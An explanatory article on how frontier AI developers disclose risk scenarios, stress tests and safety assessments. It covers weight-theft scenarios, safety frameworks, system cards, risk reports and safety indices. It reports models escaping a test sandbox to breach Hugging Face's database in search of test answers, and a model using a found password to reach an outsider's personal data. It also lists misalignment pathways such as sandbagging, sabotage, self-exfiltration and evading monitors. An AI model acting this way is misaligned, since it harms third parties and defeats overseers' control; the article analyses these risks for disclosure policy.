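# Disclosure of AI Developers' Risk Scenarios and Stress Tests to Outside Stakeholders

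## What are risk scenarios, stress tests and risk disclosures?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, plan what to do if they find any, and keep records of security breaches and accidents. They publish some of this information by choice, must disclose more under laws and stock-market rules, and keep the rest private. AI risk disclosure concerns which dangers a developer describes, to whom, in how much detail, and whether anyone else can check the account.

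Two events in 2026 drew wider attention to the subject. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and had to tell buyers about the risks. The risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

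### The basic terms

A risk scenario describes a chain of events from a cause to a harm, sometimes with a probability. In scenario analysis, analysts assume those events happen and work out the consequences for the company or for other people. For example, if the scenario is that a thief copies the model, they might ask how many people the thief could then hurt or how many customers the developer would lose.

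A model stress test is a test of how an AI model behaves under attack, pressure or unusual conditions. Testers might try to persuade the model to give instructions for a weapon, or give it a task it cannot complete honestly and see whether it cheats. A company stress test is a test of whether an organisation's money, staff and safeguards would be adequate in a specified bad scenario. A risk factor is a statement, in a company's securities filing, of something that could harm an investment in the company. A securities filing is the document a company must submit before it sells shares to the public.

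Scenarios and risk factors are descriptions, and a company can write either without having tested anything. Stress tests produce results, but a developer can do well on tests of its model's safeguards and badly on tests of its finances, or the reverse. A model may refuse every dangerous request while its developer runs out of cash, and a very rich company may still release a model that a persistent user without expertise can persuade to comply.

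### Two meanings of "stress test"

People who work on AI usually use "stress-testing" to mean testing a model. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* uses the term this way in describing an older version of Anthropic's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the older version of Anthropic's framework, if stress-testing showed that a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic would add new security protections before releasing the model.

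The term "stress test" has another meaning in finance, where it is a calculation and involves no attack on the bank. A banking supervisor specifies a shock, such as a deep recession in which house prices collapse, and each bank's losses under that shock are compared with its capital to see whether enough would remain.

A developer that "stress-tests its models" has not necessarily worked out how the company would get through a disaster, though a reader with a background in finance may assume it has. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began as a model stress test. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and was measuring how well they could attack, in what the company described as a highly isolated environment. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages,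 reached the open internet, and got into Hugging Face's production database in search of the answers to the test. OpenAI had meant to test its models and learned only by accident that its own containment had failed.

### One example: the theft of a model's weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them has most of what the developer paid for. RAND, an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). By the estimate it used, running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These prices are old, but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a copy matters more than the exact figures. The thief would also need the model's architecture,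 but might be able to infer it from the weights.

Whether this has ever happened depends on whether leaks count. RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, which is compatible with RAND's finding if a leak is not a theft. There may also have been thefts that were never made public, since the developer might be the only party that knows its weights were stolen.

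In a risk scenario for the theft of a model's weights, a group working for a foreign state might get one of its people hired at a developer under a false name. Over several months, he gains access to the servers that hold the weights and copies the weights. The group removes the model's refusals, runs it on its own machines and uses it to break into hospitals and power companies. The first step is plausible. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors about people seeking jobs there under false identities. On the later steps, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that stolen weights would pose risks like those of weights released on purpose, but potentially with none of the mitigations, and that thieves have no reputation or customers to protect.

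This is one of 38 distinct routes, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts and used their estimates to score how feasible each route would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The scores are rough averages of opinion, so they help rank the routes but don't give the probability of a theft.

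A test of the defences asks whether such an attack would work. RAND proposed five security levels, which it defined by the attacker that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attacker that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-class hackers in most of their standard operations |
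| 5 | The top cyber institutions in their top-priority operations |

Outside reviews become mandatory at level 2. At level 3, RAND adds an elite, well-funded external team that has access to designs and code and also simulates a disloyal employee. Level 2 does not cover insiders at all, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it meets level 2 and still lose its weights to the man with the false name. RAND also warned that judging which level a real system meets is difficult and even controversial, and it did not offer the levels as a compliance regime. Developers also have know-how worth stealing, which guarding the weights does not protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to this know-how, some of which an employee could pass on in a brief conversation.

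All of this tests the company's security rather than the model. A stress test of the model would examine what the thieves could do with their copy once it no longer refused any requests.

A company stress test assumes that the theft has succeeded. It examines how long the theft would go unnoticed, who has the authority to take the model offline, whether customers would leave, and whether the company could pay its bills if they did. Some of the figures needed for that last question are public. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* figure of around $450 billion in cloud-computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which the company cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that comes to between $45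 billion and $64 billion a year, so the reserves would cover two to three years of those payments with no revenue at all. This rough estimate ignores wages, the proceeds of the share sale and the company's other computing commitments, and a proper test would use the real payment dates. It would also have to cover staff, for instance whether the same security team could investigate the theft and rebuild the defences at the same time.

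A securities filing presents the theft of model weights as a risk to shareholders. A typical risk factor might read, "If an attacker obtained our model weights, our competitive position and results could suffer." Anthropic's filing treats another risk the same way. In passages that Boston 25 News quotes, it warns that models developing too fast for the company's safety measures "could adversely affect our business". Mowshowitz regards such filings as mostly boilerplate and thinks that this one plays down the danger. The filing is more informative when it reports an actual event. Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new frontier model to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) both report.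 Investors can roughly estimate the cost of a month's delay, but neither outlet reports which attackers the new safeguards would stop.

A confidential report to a regulator could give that answer. It could describe how the external team got in, which weaknesses are still open, what attempts security staff have seen and when they expect to finish repairs. Publishing the same details would help thieves. The danger that a true disclosure helps someone cause harm is called an information hazard, and RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly make public. It also argues against leaving the matter to the companies, since one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its employer. Confidential reporting is a compromise between these two concerns, but it requires the public to trust the regulator to read the report and act on it.

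### Five choices in any disclosure

What outsiders learn about the theft depends on five choices that the designer of a disclosure rule has to make.

1. What does the company disclose? "We test our defences" and "an outside team reached the weights in nine days" are both disclosures. The first is nearly worthless.
2. Who chooses the scenario? A company that picks its own can pick one that it expects to survive. A regulator has less reason to be kind, but may miss a weakness that only an engineer on the inside would think of.
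3. Who receives the result? The wider the audience, the more people can act on it, thieves included.
4. Who checks it? RAND observed that organisations left to define their own security requirements can arrive at wildly different ideas of what good security is. Without a common yardstick or an outside examiner, two companies that both claim "strong protection" may mean quite different things.
5. What follows from a bad result? Under the older Anthropic policy, a worrying test led to new protections before release. A risk factor carries no such promise: a company can warn of theft every year and change nothing.

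A rule can be strict on one of these and require nothing on another. Readers may learn less from a fully published scenario that the company chose itself and no outsider checked than from a short statement by an examiner who had access to the servers.

### Why outsiders want disclosure

The first reason is that the developer knows more than outsiders, or can at least find out more. Hugging Face knew in July that an intruder had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, but it could not easily have known where the intruder came from. Days of speculation about an "external AI agent" followed until OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI wrote that it knew this "after investigating", which suggests that it had not known at the start either. The developer's advantage therefore comes partly from access to records, such as the logs of OpenAI's own test, which Hugging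 Face could not search.

The second reason is that other people bear much of the harm. In its filing, Anthropic described a cybersecurity test whose environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. A model found a stored password there, used it to gain administrator access to an outside organisation's system and reached an individual's personal data, as NDTV reports. Neither the organisation nor the individual had any part in the decision to run the test. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such accidents, and outsiders who cannot see the risk cannot press it to spend more.

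*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on policymakers to set up "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. It also raises the concern that some kinds of incident will persist even though established technical practice could prevent them. This is a fair objection to relying on disclosure alone, because if a company knows how to prevent an accident but doesn't do so, a report helps only if someone who reads it can make the company act.

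### What different recipients need

People ask for disclosure because they have something to decide, and the decisions differ.

| Recipient | What it has to decide | What it would want to know about weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether to accept the risk, and what to ask of governments | Whether it has happened, and who could get hurt |
| Regulators | Whether to step in, and what standards to set | Test results, attempted break-ins, weaknesses still open |
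| Auditors | Whether the company's statements are true | The evidence itself: logs, test records, interviews with staff |
| Investors | Whether the shares are worth the price | Lost revenue, delays, the cost of better security |
| Insurers | Whether to offer cover, and at what premium | How likely a theft is, and how large the loss could be |
| Customers | Whether to rely on the model | Whether their data is exposed, and whether the service might stop |

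*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that regulators need to see how companies build and use AI to decide what rules it needs and to get the staff and money to enforce them. Reports from companies would also help governments with the dangers they are best placed to handle, which presumably include theft by a foreign intelligence service.

Investors ask about different things. The analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much computing capacity Anthropic had contracted for 2027 and 2028, and what would happen to its finances if the data centres were late. He also took seriously the operational risk of a model going rogue, which he said grows when AI agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. These questions are sensible for someone valuing a share, but the answers would tell a hospital or a power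 company very little about its own exposure.

The public and shareholders can also see the same fact in opposite ways. A month's delay to improve security reassures the public, but to a shareholder it is lost time. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also warns there that the directors' duty to weigh other people's interests may conflict with the company's financial performance.

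Insurers may have the hardest task, since they need to estimate a probability and a maximum loss, and the industry has little experience of AI catastrophes to base either on. Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The people harmed would bear any loss beyond what insurers and the company could pay.

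## What do AI developers publish about the risks of their models?

Developers describe the risks of their models in several kinds of document. A safety framework states the company's policy in advance, and a system card, published with a new model, reports that model's test results. In a risk report, the company makes a case for how much danger its models pose overall, including models that only its own staff use. A roadmap lists safety work the company intends to finish, and a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic has published all of these, so readers can follow a scenario through its documents to a test and a conclusion.

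### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that now have similar frameworks.

A framework starts from broad kinds of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds:

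| Threshold | A model crosses it if it could |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use them |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the few world-class specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
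| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Doubling the pace of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. For example, if developers normally train with three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows ninefold a year. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic points out that researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress.

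Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thought it better on balance to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that the company wouldn't follow in practice. That seems right, but under the old policy outsiders could work out from a bad test result what Anthropic had promised to do next, and now they often can't.

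Anthropic's policy on the theft of model weights shows why the details of such disclosures matter. For new weapons and for automated research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's security level 4, which addresses leading state hackers. For known weapons, its own plan is to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, a package of safeguards that it activated in May 2025. That same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats that the package's security standard had to withstand, according to its web page *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The standard therefore did not require Anthropic to defend against a spy it had hired under a false name, though the company may well do so anyway.

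A framework contains no test results, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on the evaluations that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic can also change the threshold, as it did for new weapons in May 2026. That threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Three months later, Anthropic reported that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to conclude that they hadn't crossed it. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about, and a threshold that nearly any good biology assistant would cross isn't much use. Still,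 a reader who compares only the conclusions of successive reports would miss that the threshold had changed.

None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking. Anthropic tests for hacking skill, which could count towards its misalignment threshold, but OpenAI treats that skill as a reason in itself to hold back a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic's choice not to have a hacking threshold looks odd after a year in which its own models and OpenAI's got into other organisations' computers during hacking tests.

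### System cards

A system card describes one model, or a small group of related models, at the time of release. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It reports that they have the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models Anthropic had released, based on a set of tests that includes one using the Firefox browser. In its alignment assessment, the card rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low", up from "very low" in earlier assessments. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, also tested the models, and Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) also names the British and American governments' AI testing institutes among its outside testers.

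Developers sometimes base a system card's conclusion on a comparison with another model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies. This approach saves work and is reasonable, since a model that is no more capable and behaves no worse should be no more dangerous. But the conclusion can be no more reliable than the earlier assessment of Fable 5. By mid-August Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, in a report covering the situation as of 15 July, before the release of Opus 5.

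OpenAI uses a similar shortcut in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model that its Astra model has since overtaken. The company generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with a setting that uses more parallel computing power for each answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could change the risks or the safeguards needed. Most of the card's results come from offline tests, so they don't directly show how the model behaves with real customers. OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the release, but people trying a product for their own work aren't necessarily looking for its worst behaviour.

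A model can also score low because the testers didn't bring out its full abilities. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason step by step. It thought a large underestimate of the model's abilities was unlikely. Even so, readers need to know how much effort the testers put into bringing out those abilities before treating a failed task as reassuring.

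### From safety cases to risk reports

Companies publish system cards when they release a model, so the cards are a poor way to learn about unreleased models. They also tend to report many separate results without drawing an overall conclusion from them. In a safety case, the developer tries to draw one by stating a claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe through sabotage", and setting out the argument and evidence for it.

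*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot safety case for Claude Opus 4, a 60-page document with nine pathways to catastrophic harm. The pilot took six months and information from hundreds of people. Writers on safety cases usually divide the possible arguments into capability (the model couldn't do it), alignment (it wouldn't) and control (the company would stop it). Bowman, who works at Anthropic, found that this division didn't work well for current models. He also said that without monitoring these models could already "do a lot of quite scary things", so the company could not rely on the capability argument.

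Anthropic called the document a risk report. It explained on its Alignment Science Blog that it was not claiming to have reached a level of safety set in advance, as the term "affirmative case" might suggest. A safety case in the strict sense can fail because it commits the developer to a claim, whereas a risk report can conclude with whatever level of risk the company finds, and the company then decides whether to accept that risk.

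Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required these reports every three to six months. Each one must cover every publicly released model and any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater misalignment or research-automation risks than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe the threats, tests, safeguards and remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also report noteworthy cases where it departed from the safeguards it previously described.

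### The August 2026 Risk Report, step by step

Anthropic's report of August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's walkthrough on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the argument about misalignment, the most formal of the report's three arguments.

A model with powerful access inside an organisation might use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. For example, it might falsify safety research results. The immediate effect would be small, but the false results would lead people to trust a more dangerous successor.

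Anthropic lists eight pathways by which this could happen:

1. The model quietly puts less effort into safety research, which is called sandbagging.
2. It deliberately sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides a way into computer code for later misaligned models to use.
4. It corrupts the data on which later models will train.
5. It copies its own weights to outside computers and runs there without supervision.
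6. It runs undetected inside Anthropic's systems.
7. It undermines research at another well-resourced AI developer.
8. It undermines decisions inside a major government.

These pathways say who might suffer and how the model might act, but not how likely any of it is. For that, Anthropic divides the misalignment itself into kinds. Some kinds it has already seen. Others it hasn't seen, and these might be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or might appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each kind is a product of three terms, which are roughly:

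*risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × chance that safeguards fail to stop it*

The ratings are mostly reassuring:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating mentioned | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some contexts | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with chance | Low |

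Anthropic bases its ratings on different kinds of evidence. It rates the chance of misalignment it has already observed as high because it has examples. It considers the harm from these cases low because it thinks the models were trying too hard to do a good job at their task. For severe and pervasive misalignment, it argues that earlier models trained in similar ways did not show it. It also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their bad behaviour was easy to notice. The walkthrough's author finds that last point weak by itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has been less confident in it since the break-in at Hugging Face.

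Anthropic argues that its safeguards would work because a model trying to do harm would probably try more than once, some of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then deal with the problem. This is plausible for a model that repeatedly inserts bad code, but much less so for one that waits for a single good opportunity. Anthropic limits this argument to harm that it could still reverse, and argues separately about self-copying and hidden copies, where it might not get a second chance. It also admits that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is inherently hard to detect.

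Nearly everything depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs of it. If that is true, the lack of evidence for severe misalignment is evidence against it. Otherwise, several of the ratings in the table no longer hold. Multiplying low ratings is reassuring only to the extent that they are based on separate evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is severely misaligned and a 10 per cent chance that monitoring misses it. If these are independent, the chance of both is 1 per cent. But if a model skilled at hiding would both pass the tests and evade the monitoring, the combined chance could be close to 10 per cent.

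Anthropic makes two further claims about risks outside the eight pathways. It considers the risk from other pathways low because it thought carefully and found only these eight. It considers deliberately engineered misalignment unlikely because an attacker would need to evade detection during training and would have little to gain. The walkthrough calls these arguments unsatisfying. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that such a list is complete, but outsiders who can see it can suggest what is missing.

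Anthropic raised its overall risk rating to "low". In the September system card, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents that occurred during hacking tests. When it published the report, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one of these incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute.

One of the models covered, which Anthropic calls Model 2, is available only inside the company. Anthropic describes it as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and has no current plans to release it. Anthropic said it was less confident about this model's risks than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements, Axios reported. Claude now writes a large majority of the code in the company's products, which has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice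 as fast, according to The Next Web. The company is therefore getting closer to the threshold for automated research while its tests for that threshold are becoming less useful, and once they stop working it has to rely more on judgement.

The report also discloses a departure from Anthropic's stated safeguards that no test would have revealed. For eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million of its contractors' chats with Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The policy requires the company to report departures of this kind. Anthropic redacted a separate incident from the report.

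### Redaction and outside review

Anthropic allows itself to remove material from the public version of a report for legal reasons or to protect public safety, someone's privacy or its own intellectual property. It must disclose that it made each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full text. The public version can still be uninformative in places. In the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, one entry reads only "Appendix redacted".

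An outsider who sees the full text can tell readers whether the missing passages matter. METR did this twice for reports from February 2026. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, along with other material, for its review. For the Risk Report's section on automated research, METR saw five redacted passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. This finding means that the report gave readers too little reason to believe the risk was low, not that the risk was high. Most readers would have had trouble establishing this without METR.

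The reviews also affected the documents. In both cases METR (2026) published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. Anthropic has also made at least one important correction of its own. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. This detail is easy to miss but makes a large difference to how much the test proves.

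The policy requires a full outside review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its leaders and governing bodies decide whether the redactions are significant. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything and may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential information.

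Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request an outside review. It did not request one for the August report. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought it should request one next time at the very least. The case for doing so is strong because the August report raised the risk rating and covered a model that the public could not use.

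### Roadmaps and reports of misuse

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, such as preventing the theft of models. The goals are not binding commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress, but they have deadlines, so readers can notice if the company misses one.

According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal team that could find jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) better than all the participants in its reward programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October. This is a good goal because it specifies whom the team has to outperform. The earlier goal of launching ambitious "moonshot" security projects was much easier to meet, since a company can launch a project that later fails. Anthropic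 replaced it in April with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

Developers also publish accounts of misuse that has already happened. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers. Such cases can show whether the scenarios in a framework resemble what attackers do. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had caught, so readers cannot calculate from them how common misuse is.

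### How the documents compare

No single document covers everything, and some of the differences are easy to overlook:

| Document | Scenarios | How it expresses risk | Models used only internally | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Weapons, misalignment, automated research | Thresholds | Rules for when reports must cover them | Roughly yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures |
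| Anthropic's system card, September 2026 | Misalignment and hacking, among others | "Low" for alignment risk | Published for a release | METR tested the models |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 | Misalignment, automated research, weapons | Ratings in words for misalignment | Includes Model 2 | The Trust requested no review |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, April 2026 | Risks of the released model and its Pro setting | Test results | Published for a release | Feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners |

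The ratings for misalignment are given in words, whereas an insurer or a bank supervisor would want numbers. This is defensible, since a figure such as 0.3 per cent would suggest a precision that nobody has. But words make it hard to tell how much changed when the rating went from "very low" to "low", or whether another developer's "low" means the same thing. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and thinks that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

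### Stress tests of the company itself

These documents all mainly cover models and the safeguards around them. Anthropic's list of what a Risk Report must contain does not include an analysis of whether the company could withstand a long halt to training, a major breach or the loss of a key supplier, though Anthropic could choose to add one.

A halt to training is the most surprising omission, because the idea of a pause is central to the policy. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause, arguing that a developer that paused alone would fall behind, but it says it would still strongly consider pausing in some circumstances. How believable that is depends partly on money and staff. The company would have a real choice if it could stop training for six months and still pay for its computing and keep its researchers. Otherwise, the people deciding whether a model was too dangerous would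 also be deciding whether the company survived.

Developers publish more about major breaches, but mostly about how to prevent them. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers the security of model weights in about two pages, under the headings "Overview" and "Notable security controls".

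## How complete and accurate are these publications?

Outsiders can check whether a publication is complete by comparing it with a list of what readers need, and several research groups have done this for AI developers. Accuracy is harder to check because most of the evidence is inside the company. An accident sometimes makes that evidence public, and then anyone can compare what happened with what the company had written beforehand. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face allows an unusually detailed comparison.

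### What safety frameworks leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, based on practices in aviation, nuclear power and banking. It includes quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute a particular one.

The scores run from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that an imaginary company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

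| Dimension | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The median company could triple its score by copying its competitors, so strict criteria do not fully explain the low scores. The gap is largest for governance, perhaps because companies can adopt committees and audits from other industries. For risk analysis, even a hypothetical company that copied the best of its competitors' practices would score only 39 per cent, and some of the methods needed to score higher may not exist yet.

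Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody has thought of yet. Their frameworks list familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, but hardly describe how staff would notice unlisted ones. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks tend to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining how to measure them. A usable definition might be "no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people" (an invented example). For loss of control over a model, companies mostly describe research they would like to do. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

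These scores measure what a company has written. A careful company scores badly if its document is thin, and a company could score well by writing down promises it doesn't keep. Scoring also involves judgement, and Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a version of its framework that it has since rewritten. But the criticism about wording doesn't depend on the exact scores, because a company that writes that it "may consider" a pause can decide anything later without breaking its promise.

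### Two indices of developers

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades companies on what they do as well as what they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, describes the method of the previous edition, in which an independent panel of experts judged the companies and a survey gave the companies a chance to supply information. The July 2026 grades include these:

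| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

A company can tell the public a lot about a problem without having a good plan for it. Every company got a higher grade for information sharing than for existential safety, which concerns preparation for the most extreme risks. The gap is largest for Anthropic.

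A single grade can also hide important changes. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ from the previous edition, yet Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The grades also do not certify how safely any particular model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes.

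Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies only on what they disclose about their models, using 100 indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score was 40 out of 100, a significant fall from the year before. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The same article reports that these two companies share no information about their training data, the risks of their models or what they do to reduce those risks.

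Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would be about 45 across the other 11 companies. One of the researchers joined Google in October 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that they had finished the scores by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

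### What the largest listed companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much lower standard. It looked for any public statement by a company recognising that a particular AI risk exists or is relevant, even if the company didn't mention doing anything about it. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to the welfare of AI systems. The search went beyond annual securities filings, in which earlier research had found mostly legal and competitive concerns.

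They sampled 200 companies, the 100 largest in the world by stock-market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. To estimate results for the top 1,000, they counted each randomly drawn company as nine. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company.

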